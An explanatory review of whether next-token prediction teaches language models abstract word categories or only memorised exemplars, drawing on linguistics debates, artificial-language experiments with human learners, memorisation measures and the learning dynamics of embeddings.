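# Can next-token prediction teach a language model abstract categories? Memorisation and structured generalisation

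## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Engineers train it by next-token prediction, which means showing it an enormous amount of text and adjusting it until it gives high probability to what actually comes next. People who speak a language treat words as members of categories such as noun and verb, which lets them produce and understand sentences that nobody has said before. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a neural network can learn such categories from text alone, or whether it only stores examples and some measure of how similar they are.

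### Next-token prediction

A language model might be trained on the sentence "The cat chased a mouse." Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has an embedding, a vector of numbers that starts out random. The model combines the embeddings of "The cat chased a" and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program scores this prediction with the cross-entropy loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) simplifies this loss to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the model gives "mouse" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, using natural logarithms. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero.

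The program makes the same calculation at every position in the text ("cat" after "The", "chased" after "The cat") and averages the losses. It then slightly changes all the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that include the embeddings, to lower that average. It repeats this over the whole body of text.

The model learns only from distributional information, meaning which words occur in which contexts. No one labels "mouse" as a noun for it. If "mouse" and "bird" end up with similar embeddings, that is because the similarity helped to lower the loss. Chatbots are then trained further on instructions and human preferences, but the dispute concerns this first stage. Some of the evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model that learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Its results are good evidence about distributional learning but less direct evidence about next-token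 prediction.

### Exemplars, categories, rules and memorisation

An exemplar is a single remembered instance, such as one occasion of hearing "the cat slept". A category is a set of items that a learner treats alike in some respect, even if they differ in others. Psychologists have proposed two main accounts of how people form categories, which Jones compares in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*. According to prototype theories, people average the instances they meet and store the average. According to exemplar theories, people store the instances themselves and classify a new case by its similarity to all of them. Jones reports that research on human categorisation has largely favoured exemplar theories, partly because people can learn categories whose members are too varied for a single average to represent.

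A rule is stricter than either. As McClelland and Patterson describe the idea, a rule for the English past tense applies uniformly to any verb stem, regardless of its meaning, sound or frequency. Someone who has the rule will add "-ed" to an invented verb as readily as to "walk", whereas someone who generalises from exemplars will do so more readily when the invented verb resembles many regular verbs.

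Memorisation needs more care, because the everyday test for it, whether someone can reproduce an item, does not work for language models. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have stored them, or it may have done the multiplication. Their solution is to compare the trained model, M, with a reference model, R, that stands for the general pattern in the data. The amount of a text x that M has memorised is then

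H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, given the models named after the bar. In practice Morris and colleagues estimate these lengths from probabilities. If R gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, its description takes 10 bits. If M gives it 1 in 8, the description takes 3, and M has memorised 7 bits of the sentence beyond what the general pattern supplies.

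They applied this measure to hundreds of models and found that GPT-type networks could hold about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until that capacity was full, then memorised particular items less as they began to generalise. On this definition, memorisation and generalisation are both matters of degree, and one model can do plenty of both. The measure depends on the reference R, though. For real text, R was a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, so a passage that both models had stored word for word would count as part of the general pattern.

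### Why correct answers on familiar text prove little

A model that continues "The cat chased a" with "mouse" may be using a category of nouns, or it may be repeating a sentence from its training text. Grammar tests are ambiguous in the same way when their items resemble the training text. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out that a simple model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A higher probability also doesn't always mean that a sentence is grammatical. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because the words in the second sentence are rarer.

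New items are a better test, but they do not settle the matter by themselves. In a classic 1968 experiment that Jones recounts, Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people dot patterns that were distorted copies of a prototype the participants never saw. Afterwards people classified the prototype better than other new patterns, and after a delay they classified it better than the patterns they had studied. An abstracted, stored prototype could explain these results, but so could storing only the individual patterns. In the 1980s Douglas Hintzman reproduced the main results with MINERVA 2, a program that stores every pattern separately and no prototype. It compares a new pattern with all the stored ones and gives the most similar ones the most weight. The prototype does well because it lies in the middle of the stored patterns.

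So a test has to include cases where overall similarity points to one answer and membership of the category to another.

### Three levels of generalisation

Claims that a model "generalises" can mean quite different things, and the literature often runs them together.

The least demanding case is a new combination of known words. The best-known example is Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Chomsky argued that neither this sentence nor its reversal had ever occurred in English, and that a statistical model would therefore reject both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only counts word sequences. To do better, a learner must have met each word in contexts that it shares with other words of its kind, so that what it has learned from "dogs sleep" can carry over to "ideas sleep". It also needs enough different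 contexts to discover when a word belongs to two categories. Steven Pinker pointed out in 1979 that a learner who hears that people "must survive", "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" could conclude that they also "must rabbits", because "fish" appears after both "must" and "eat".

A model that handles new combinations of familiar words may still fail to place a new word in a known category. The embedding of a familiar word such as "cat" has been shaped by many small adjustments, while the embedding of a new word starts from random numbers. Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, illustrate the task with the invented words "wug" and "dax". After "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax", a learner should prefer "wug" in "they can find the ___" and "dax" in "it is quite ___ of you". One sentence per word can be enough if it allows only one category for the word and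 the learner already knows that category from other words.

A wholly new category is harder still to learn, because the learner can't rely on a familiar one. Suppose an English text contains the phrases "three lome pencils", "two lome ropes", "four pring plates" and "six pring blankets". English has no class of words that behaves like "lome" and "pring", though many languages do. To fill the gap in "five ___ sticks", a learner has to work out that the new words form a set and that the choice between them depends on shape. This requires at least two contrasting markers and usually several nouns with each. The nouns used with a marker must also share something the learner can detect. For a model trained only on text, this has to be the other contexts in which the nouns occur. One example of each marker would be enough only for a learner that already had an overhypothesis, a general belief about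 how categories of that type are organised.

### The past-tense model of 1986

The modern dispute began when Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, presented a network that turned verb stems into past-tense forms. Its input units represented triples of phonetic features in the stem, and its output units represented triples in the past form. Learning changed only the strengths of the connections between them. The same connections handled "walk/walked" and "go/went", and during training the network made some of the same errors as children. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that people's knowledge of their language need not rest on explicit rules.

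The network was much less reliable on new verbs. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which argues for a symbolic model instead, reports that the network gave wrong or ambiguous forms for 37 of the 86 verbs in the test set. Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. It led to the dual-route view, which holds that a rule produces regular past tenses, while speakers memorise irregular ones and occasionally extend them by analogy (for example, "sing/sang" might lead to "spling/splang").

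McClelland and Patterson later compared what the two sides predicted. If children acquire a rule, regular inflection should appear suddenly and should not depend on a verb's sound or meaning. If they learn as a network does, it should appear gradually and depend on both. McClelland and Patterson judged that human data fitted the network account on each of these points. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear which side had won. Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) then showed that most of the 1988 criticisms do not apply to newer networks. A follow-up, *Are we there yet?* (2019), also found that most of the old problems had gone, but found too little evidence to call such networks good models of human inflection.

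Researchers gave all these networks pairs of verb stems and past-tense forms, so the networks, unlike a language model, never had to learn which words were verbs. Jeffrey Elman took up that problem in 1990 with a small network that learned to predict the next word. Its internal states fell into groups that matched word classes.

### Ambridge's exemplar account and the replies to it

Proponents of stored abstractions hold that a learner forms lasting representations of categories such as noun, separate from the memories they came from. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, rejected this altogether for child language. On Ambridge's radical exemplar account, children store the utterances they hear, and they produce and understand new ones by analogy across many stored exemplars. They make these analogies on the spot, weighting the exemplars by their similarity for the task at hand.

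Ambridge had two main arguments. The first is that no abstraction seems to correctly separate possible from impossible forms. One that allows "netted" and "bet" has to exclude "setted", and splitting the category to do this makes it more like a list of verbs. The second is that people show traces of particular exemplars, which an abstraction would have discarded. For instance, they prefer new inflected forms that resemble existing ones, and they do better with word sequences they have met often.

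The sharpest reply, Adger's *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, concerned syntax. The sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed" can mean that he stored the picture in the shed, or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. The question "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" has only the storage meaning, although analogy with the original sentence predicts both. Adger argues that to get this right, a speaker must represent "in the shed" as part of a larger noun phrase on the second reading but not on the first, a difference that nothing in the surface words marks. Adger also notes that children hardly ever hear more than two possessors in a row, yet adults accept "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail".

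Other critics turned to psychology. *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?* observes that some categories are much easier to learn than others from the same number of exemplars, which is puzzling if learners store only exemplars. Messenger, Hardy and Coumel (2020), in *An exemplar model should be able to explain all syntactic priming phenomena*, argue that the exemplar account cannot explain abstract priming, in which hearing a sentence structure makes people more likely to use it again with different words. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020), in *Abstractions are good for brains and machines*, cite recordings from monkeys that had learned to sort images of cats and dogs. Many neurons in one region responded to particular images, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to the category. Schuler and colleagues conclude that brains store both exemplars and categories.

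In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) softened his position. He called the choice "something of a false dichotomy" and proposed that people store exemplars but re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, much as BERT and GPT-3 do. Adger's argument has less force against this version, because a system with intermediate representations can compare sentences by something other than their surface form.

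Misra and Kim similarly argue that a network's weights hold a summary of its training exemplars, and that this summary behaves like an abstraction. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, picked random points in the regions where familiar nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lay, and turned those points back into embeddings for invented words. With no further training, BERT put the invented words in the right kind of sentence 70 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of categories, where chance was 50 per cent. The invented words had never been used and were each generated from only two coordinates, so BERT could not have relied on the peculiarities of any one remembered word. However, the regions consist of familiar words, so an exemplar theorist could describe the result as similarity to known nouns.

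### Why a network makes the choice hard to state

In older programs, one could look inside to see whether they stored abstractions or records. Jones compares two programs that learn word meanings from the same table of words and documents. Latent semantic analysis stores an abstraction, because it compresses the table during learning and loses most of the detail. Peter Kwantes's Constructed Semantics Model keeps the table's rows as records and combines them only when someone presents a word. Despite this difference, both come to treat synonyms as similar even if the synonyms never occur together.

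Neither stored examples nor abstract categories can simply be read off a language model. Every training sentence changes weights that thousands of other sentences have also changed, so there is no separate record of "the cat slept" and no separate entry for "noun". People on opposite sides can therefore cite the same model. Arguing against Ambridge, Schuler and colleagues offered BERT's word vectors as an example of learned abstract classes. Ambridge then used BERT to illustrate abstractions made of exemplars. In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ambridge called large language models an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar without abstract rules or categories, since they do not build any "except in the most distributed, emergent sense". Much of the dispute is about whether distributed categories count as categories. Someone who thinks they do will take the same models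 as proof that prediction produces categories. Some researchers doubt that the distinction between stored examples and abstract categories is well defined for such systems at all.

The training data cannot settle whether a model has learned abstract categories. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to the inference from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings". By the same reasoning, they say, people who learn language from sound could represent only sound. Whether a given network represents more than strings is an empirical question, and researchers can test it without first deciding what to call the contents of the weights. They can measure which new items the learning extends to, how much the model's answers depend on resemblance to particular training items, and how altering its internal states changes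 its predictions.

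## When people form word categories from shared contexts

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people can form word categories from shared contexts by teaching volunteers a small invented language. Its words have no meaning, so the only clue to a word's category is which other words occur near it. The experimenters write every sentence, so they know which permitted combinations the learners have never encountered.

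### Smith's two-word languages

K. H. Smith posed this problem in 1966 with a design called the MN/PQ language. Each two-word sentence is either an M word followed by an N word or a P word followed by a Q word. Frank and Gibson (2011), in *Overcoming Memory Limitations in Rule Learning*, used a version in which "trund" and "hram" were M words, "lipf" and "frunt" were N words, and "omf" was a Q word, so "hram lipf" is a sentence but "hram omf" is not. A word's sound doesn't indicate its class, so a learner has to notice that "trund" and "hram" come before the same words, and that P words never do.

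Smith used letters in place of words and showed people only some of the permitted pairs (six of the nine MN pairs, for example). People later accepted the missing MN and PQ pairs, but they accepted MQ and PN pairs just as readily. They had learned that M and P come first and that N and Q come second, but not that M goes with N and P with Q. Learning positions is still a kind of generalisation. Reeder, Newport and Aslin recount in *From shared contexts to syntactic categories* (2013) that when Smith used a simpler language with only two classes, people trying to recall the pairs they had seen also wrote down permitted pairs they had not seen. The four-class language is harder because its cues conflict: word order groups M with P, and only the choice of the second word separates them.

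Frank and Gibson suspected that people failed because they couldn't keep enough sentences in mind to compare them. They gave 48 people 14 of the 18 sentences of an MN/PQ language, either as recordings to replay at will, as a printed list, or on cards to arrange as they liked. Each person then divided 100 dollars among four possible endings for a new sentence, one from each class. The average bet on the right ending was 61 dollars with cards, 39 with the list and 32 with recordings, where chance was 25. So the sentences contain enough information, and limited memory is part of the reason people don't find it. However, sorting cards is more like solving a puzzle than picking up a language, and it did not help everyone. Five of the 16 people with cards were almost perfect, but another five had learned only the positions, as Smith's participants had. Researchers have since trained transformers,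 the networks behind current language models, on languages of the same design.

### Cues of sound and meaning

Results like Smith's persuaded many psychologists that contexts alone are too weak a cue. Martin Braine argued that the members of a class must also share something learners can perceive, such as an ending or a kind of meaning. Frigo and McDonald studied endings and other sound markers in classes modelled on grammatical gender, and LouAnn Gerken and colleagues tested infants. Lany and Gómez (2012) conclude from this work that adults and 17-month-olds learn which words go together only when several cues point to the same classes. They add that children learn such relationships more easily in Italian, which marks them reliably, than in English.

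A cue of this kind could help because, if all the M words end alike, a learner can group them by sound and then needs to learn only one fact about what follows the group. The shared ending could also make the sentences easier to remember. Frank and Gibson interpret the benefit of cues to meaning in this way.

Similarity of sound or meaning cannot fully explain when people form word categories, because many real categories lack it. Reeder and colleagues point out that children learn grammatical gender even though it is often arbitrary in meaning. When a word's meaning suggests one class and its contexts suggest another, its contexts usually determine the class. Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank (2012), in *Semantic Coherence Facilitates Distributional Learning of Word Meanings*, described the experimental results on learning from contexts alone as mixed, which left open what makes such learning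 succeed or fail.

### A category defined only by its contexts

Reeder and colleagues set an easier problem than Smith's and varied the evidence systematically. Their language had one category of interest, X, with three words. An X word always came after one of three A words and before one of three B words. Some sentences also had a Q word at the start, an R word at the end, or both, so X words had no fixed position. The grammar was therefore (Q)AXB(R), with sentences such as "flairb tomber mawg" and "spad flairb tomber mawg frag".

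The language had three words in each of the classes A, X and B, which gives 27 possible AXB strings. Students listened to sentences built on some of these strings and then rated three-word strings from 1 (definitely not from the language) to 5 (definitely from it). The ungrammatical strings had the form AXA or BXB.

In experiments 1 and 2, each X word occurred with every A word and every B word, though not in every combination of the two. In experiments 3 and 4, each X word occurred with only two of the A words and two of the B words, and the missing A and B words varied between X words. Experiment 4 played the sentences of experiment 3 three times as often.

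| Experiment | Strings heard, of 27 | Overlap between X words' contexts | Listening time | Rating of heard strings | Rating of held-out strings | Rating of ungrammatical strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Full | 20 min | 3.78 | 3.69 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 9 | Full | 10 min | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 9 | Partial | 10 min | 3.79 | 3.48 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 9 | Partial | 30 min | 4.01 | 3.46 | 2.01 |

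With full overlap, people showed no reliable preference for the strings they had heard over the held-out ones, even when they had heard only a third of the possible strings. With partial overlap, they rated the heard strings higher, and more listening widened the difference from 0.31 to 0.55. They still rated the held-out strings well above the ungrammatical ones.

Memory for whole sentences or three-word sequences cannot explain these ratings, since it would have led people in every experiment to prefer the strings they had heard. Familiarity with particular pairs of A and B words cannot explain them either, because each pair occurred equally often within an experiment, and 16 times in both experiments 2 and 3. But people could have relied on memory for two-word sequences. In the first two experiments, every held-out string consisted of an AX pair and an XB pair that people had heard separately,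 so an exemplar theorist could say that people accepted the new strings because they resembled the old ones.

### A new word heard in one context

A fifth experiment ruled out this explanation by adding a fourth X word, which occurred between only one A word and one B word. At the test it appeared between other A and B words, so people had not heard it next to either neighbour before. Four groups of 16 people heard the added word in languages that otherwise matched those of experiments 1 to 4.

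In all four groups, people rated these strings well above ungrammatical strings with the same word. In the group with the richest evidence about the other X words, the average ratings were 3.59 for the heard string, 3.28 for the new ones and 2.61 for the ungrammatical ones. Memory for two-word sequences can't produce this result. Reeder and colleagues suggest that learners record the contexts of each word, group words whose contexts are similar enough, and then expect a new word that shares one of a group's contexts to appear in the others.

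They also concluded that with strong evidence people extend the category to the new word completely, because the difference between 3.59 and 3.28 was not statistically reliable. This conclusion is less secure, because the difference is as large as the one that counted as reliable in experiment 3, which had more participants and more test items per person. In a later experiment with equally rich evidence, Schuler, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Zipfian Frequency Variations on Category Formation*, found a reliable difference, with 3.77 for the heard string and 3.18 for the new ones. People seem to treat a word they have met in one context as a probable but not quite full member of the category.

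We could also describe the result without categories, as similarity between words that have occurred in similar contexts. Reeder and colleagues consider whether their learners had only a set of linked contexts and no category. They think this is unlikely, but mainly because of their modelling and other experiments.

### Common and rare words

In real languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. A learner who judged categories by raw counts might put "milk" and "typhoid" in different classes. Schuler and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three X words that occurred 18, 66 and 132 times. Each word appeared in six AXB strings, so the rarest word occurred 3 times in each string and the most common 22 times. In both cases, however, each string accounted for one sixth of the word's occurrences.

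People rated strings with the rarest word lower overall, but they generalised equally well for all three words. The average ratings were 3.54 for heard strings and 3.52 for held-out ones. When the contexts overlapped only partly, the averages were 3.96 and 3.63, and again there was no sign that the difference depended on word frequency. Schuler and colleagues infer that people use conditional probabilities (how often a context occurs given the word) rather than absolute counts.

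The word that appeared in only one context occurred 18 times, as often as the rarest of the other three, but people extended it less readily. The variety of contexts mattered more than how often people heard a word. However, the most common word was only about seven times as frequent as the rarest, and word frequencies in real vocabularies vary far more.

### Accidental and forbidden gaps

A combination a learner has never heard may be missing by accident or because the language forbids it. English speakers say "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book", and children rarely hear anyone explain this. They can still infer it, because the longer they listen without hearing an expected combination, the less likely it is that its absence is an accident. This would explain why more listening made people more cautious in Reeder's experiment 4.

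People don't seem to apply this reasoning strictly. In experiment 3, each X word occurred 48 times and never with one of the three A words. If the language allowed all three equally and each hearing were an independent sample, the chance of never hearing a given A word would be less than one in 100 million. Yet people gave held-out strings with an unheard pair an average rating of 3.41, closer to the rating of heard strings than to that of ungrammatical ones. This may be because the 48 hearings came from only three different AXB strings. If people counted strings instead of hearings, the chance of missing a given A word would be about 30 per cent.

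The most recent treatment of gaps comes from Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*. Before a learner can hear an expression, the language has to permit it, someone has to have a reason to express its meaning, and that person has to choose it over the alternatives. Multiplying the last two probabilities gives θ, the rate at which a permitted expression would occur. If the learner knows θ, then after n occasions without the expression

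odds that it is permitted = earlier odds × (1 − θ)ⁿ

Suppose one expression seems 90 per cent likely to be permitted and, if permitted, would occur on 30 per cent of occasions. Another seems 60 per cent likely to be permitted and would then occur on 4 per cent of occasions. After six occasions without either, the probability of being permitted falls to 51 per cent for the first and 54 per cent for the second. The first falls further because, if permitted, it would have been more likely to appear.

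Learners seldom know θ, and it can differ between speakers or settings. Zhao calculates the probability that a permitted expression is absent 16 times in a row when each setting has its own unknown rate, averaging 0.2. The probability is 0.234 if all 16 absences fall in one setting, 0.071 if they are spread over four settings, and 0.028 if each falls in a different setting. A single speaker who happens to avoid the expression could easily explain 16 absences in one setting, but hardly 16 absences in different settings. The learner's experience with related expressions also matters. In one calculation, a learner is 80 per cent sure that an expression is permitted before meeting 16 absences. That confidence falls to 70 per cent if related expressions appeared on none of 12 other occasions, but to 4 per cent if they appeared on six of them.

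These results describe an ideal reasoner, and nobody has yet tested whether people give more weight to absences spread over several settings. Recordings of 11 families do support one premise. The families differed in how they used "a" and "the" with the same nouns more than chance would predict.

### What the contexts supply and what people add

Zhao also measured how much information about categories the contexts contain, using 30 artificial languages in which certain nouns never occurred next to any determiner (a word like "the"). A formula scored each unseen pair by whether the determiner and the noun tended to come before the same later words. After only 120 sentences, a permitted pair outscored a forbidden one 94.5 per cent of the time. When Zhao shuffled the later words between sentences, this fell to 51 per cent, about chance. A learner that makes the right comparison can therefore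 work out from contexts alone which new combinations a language permits.

People may make such comparisons partly because of what they already know. Reeder's participants were adult English speakers, who had long experience with word classes. Reeder and colleagues mention that young children behaved much like adults when the contexts overlapped fully, but children of that age also know a language. An experiment in which people learned sequences of button presses gave similar results, so the ability may not be specific to language.

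People can also use meaning to interpret the absence of a word from a construction. In five experiments by Anna Samara and colleagues, which Zhao reanalysed, two groups of adults or children heard the same sentences equally often. For one group, two constructions described the same kind of event, so hearing one implied that the speaker had chosen not to use the other. The constructions described different kinds of events for the other group. On average, the first group was 0.85 points more reluctant, on a five-point scale, to use a familiar word in the construction where they had never heard it. A model trained only on those sentences would have received identical data in both conditions. Ordinary text contains hints about what a writer meant, but a learner who only counts expressions cannot distinguish how often a meaning comes up from how often people choose a particular form for it.

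Next-token prediction does not guarantee the right comparison either. Zhao trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, on six of the artificial languages. The networks separated permitted from forbidden pairs perfectly for nouns that had followed determiners in training. For nouns that never had, two versions of the network scored 56 and 48 per cent, where chance was 50. Each network had only 40 hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large models. But those nouns never followed a determiner in the training sentences, so giving every such pair a low probability was the accurate prediction.

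## What the prediction objective rewards in theory

A model that predicts its training sentences accurately, as Zhao's networks did, may still make wrong predictions for new sentences from the same language. The model that minimises loss on a fixed body of text differs from the one that minimises loss on an endless supply of new text.

### What minimises the loss

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups a training text by context. The context "She is excellent at her role as a" may occur many times, with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" after it at different frequencies. If p stands for these observed frequencies and q for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

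H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is in the training text and which no model can reduce. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It is zero only if the two match exactly.

The best possible model of a fixed text therefore reproduces its frequencies and gives zero probability to any token that never followed a given context. Language models turn their scores into probabilities with softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so training can only approach the minimum loss as the weights grow without limit. A model close to this minimum has memorised the text in Morris and colleagues' sense, because it also matches the sample's chance patterns.

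If every training sentence is new, the same formula applies with the true probabilities of the language in place of the observed frequencies. In a language where any N word can follow any M word, the true distribution gives some probability to every M–N pair, including pairs nobody has produced. However, minimising the loss determines only the model's predictions. A complete table of permitted pairs would have the same loss as a model with two categories, so the formula alone does not determine which of them training will produce.

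### A language with fifty words in each class

Suppose Smith's MN/PQ language has 50 words in each of its four classes, and all the permitted MN and PQ pairs are equally likely. The training text pairs each first word with only 40 of its 50 permitted partners, all equally often. The table shows the loss on the second word, in bits.

| What the learner knows | Pairs in the training text | Permitted pairs missing from it | New text, on average |
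|---|---|---|---|
| Only which words come second | 6.64 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| The categories | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| The pairs it has seen, with 1% kept for all other second words | 5.34 | 12.55 | 6.78 |
| Only the pairs it has seen | 5.32 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Like the first learner, Smith's participants had to choose among 100 second words. Learning that N words follow M words halves the number of options and lowers the loss by exactly one bit, so the objective rewards learning the categories. But a learner who memorises the 40 partners of each word has a loss of log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits instead of log₂ 50 = 5.64, a further reduction of 0.32 bits on the training text. In a real sample, some of the 40 partners would also occur more often than others, and the memoriser would lower their loss further by matching those frequencies.

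Memorising is a disadvantage on new text, where a fifth of the pairs did not appear in the training text. Even a memoriser that reserves 1 per cent of its probability for unseen words does worse there than a learner that has learned only which position each word takes, because it has to spread that 1 per cent over 50 impossible Q words as well as the ten missing N words.

On the training text, then, the objective favours memorising. If a model generalises instead, the reason must be fresh text, too little capacity to store the pairs, or the path training takes towards the minimum loss.

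### Fresh text and limited capacity

About 80 random occurrences of an M word would leave ten of its partners unseen. After 500 occurrences, the chance that any given partner is still missing is about 1 in 24,000. Enough fresh text therefore fills the accidental gaps between common words and removes the advantage a memorising model gained from them. Gaps always remain for rare words and long contexts. But a model that reads each passage only once has to predict it before training on it, so memorising earlier passages helps only where the new one repeats them.

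In practice, developers sometimes train on the same text more than once. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) describes language models that made 100 passes over datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and reports how much fresh text would have given the same loss on held-out text. Repetition was worth more when the dataset was larger. Training many times on a small text is thus closest to the case in which the objective favours memorising.

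A model too small to store a table of pairs needs a shorter description of the language. In the enlarged language the table would contain 4,000 pairs, whereas the categories require one fact about each of 200 words. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, proved upper and lower bounds on the number of distinct contexts for which a transformer can match arbitrary next-token probabilities. The bounds agree up to a constant factor, though the lower bounds are for single-layer transformers. The paper's experiments suggest that a network with just enough parameters to memorise a text can learn to do so by ordinary training. Limited capacity therefore forces a model to compress a text only if the text has more distinct contexts than the model can memorise.

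*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this trade-off in language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers continued training partly trained models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight invented entities. The entities formed a family tree in which closer relatives shared more properties. One entity also had a property that the text never mentioned for its nearest relative. The models came to give this property a higher probability for the relative than they gave the properties of more distant entities. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared.

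With the same amount of data, larger models memorised the sentences faster but showed less of this generalisation. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model relies less on the categories because it can soon store each fact separately. Models trained beforehand on more ordinary text generalised more. Every batch contained the same few facts for 5,000 training steps, so the result may not hold for facts that appear only once or twice in training.

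### Why shared structure comes first

The basic method for adjusting a model's weights is gradient descent. Its effect is easiest to follow in a model that has one embedding for each first word and one for each second word, and scores a pair by the dot product of the two (a number that is large when they point the same way). Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, write out the updates for a model of this kind. For the example they amount to

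change in a first word's embedding ∝ sum over second words of (observed frequency − predicted probability) × second word's embedding

and the same with the roles of first and second words exchanged.

At the start, the model gives each of the 100 second words a probability of about 0.01. Each of the 40 partners of "trund" has an observed frequency of 0.025, so the difference is +0.015. For the other 60 words it is −0.01. The update therefore moves "trund" towards its 40 partners and away from the rest. The M word "hram" shares on average 32 of its 40 partners with "trund", so it moves in much the same direction, while the P words move the other way.

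Meanwhile, each N word moves towards the M words that preceded it. As the M words become more alike, their effects on the N words add up. Even if "trund" never occurred before "lipf", "trund" has moved towards the N words in general and "lipf" towards the M words in general, so their dot product rises and the model gives the unseen pair a higher probability. The training text pushes against this pair only through the few terms that involve it, while some 2,000 observed MN pairs push the two classes together. The missing pairs also differ from word to word, so their effects partly cancel. The model takes longer to rule out "trund lipf" because it has to separate "trund" from the other M words in one small respect.

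Singular value decomposition makes this argument exact by breaking a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, each linking a grouping of the rows to a grouping of the columns. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. Here, the table has the 100 first words as rows and the 100 second words as columns, with a 1 for each pair in the training text and a 0 elsewhere. Its two strongest patterns both have a singular value of 40. One is common to all words, and the other separates M and N words from P and Q words. If the gaps are random, the strongest pattern among them has a singular value of about 6.

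Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact solution for how a simple network learns such patterns. The network has two layers of weights and no other processing, so its hidden layer plays the part of an embedding. If it starts with very small weights, the time it takes to learn a pattern with singular value s is

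t ≈ (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small initial strength of the pattern. Each layer's weights grow in proportion to the strength of the other layer's, so a pattern grows slowly at first and then quickly, and a strong one takes off earlier. Leaving aside the logarithm, the network would learn the categories of the fifty-word language about seven times sooner than the strongest pattern in the gaps. It would learn the gaps eventually.

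Learning the categories before the exceptions depends on the embeddings. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with a single layer of weights, which connects each input directly to each output, learns strong and weak patterns at about the same time. This network has the same loss and can represent the same predictions as one with embeddings, but it has no stage at which it has learned the categories and not yet memorised the exceptions.

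Their example has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and a few properties of each. The network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. Between these two stages, it temporarily predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what the salmon shares with the canary but not how they differ. The probability of "trund lipf" rises for the same reason. Whether such a prediction is a useful generalisation or an error depends on the language, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two cases until it learns the weaker patterns.

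A network may not learn small or indistinct categories. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and a category whose typical features occur in 60 per cent of its members and 20 per cent of other items. Under a formula that Saxe and colleagues derive, a network can learn this category if the category has 40 members and 40 typical features, but not if it has 35 of each, because random coincidences in the data would then hide it.

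### How far the argument applies to language models

Saxe and colleagues assume a linear network, uncorrelated inputs and a squared-error loss. Language models are nonlinear, their contexts overlap, and they are trained with a cross-entropy loss. Garrod and colleagues show that under cross-entropy the patterns affect one another's growth, and they could reduce the learning equations to equations for the patterns' strengths only in a special case. But the two losses lead to the same behaviour while the weights are small, so the argument is strongest at the beginning of training.

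In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) applied the same analysis to tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories and Wikipedia. Most single patterns had no clear meaning, but combinations of the five to seven strongest picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In a separate test with sentences about organisms, a two-layer transformer distinguished animals from plants within 20 passes over the data and learned finer groups between the 40th and 200th passes.

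Their theory lets the model adjust each context's embedding freely, and assumes that embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. A real transformer has to compute a context's embedding from its tokens, and usually has far fewer dimensions than words. The strongest patterns in ordinary text also aren't necessarily parts of speech. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that closing brackets and other punctuation are common among the patterns in the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models.

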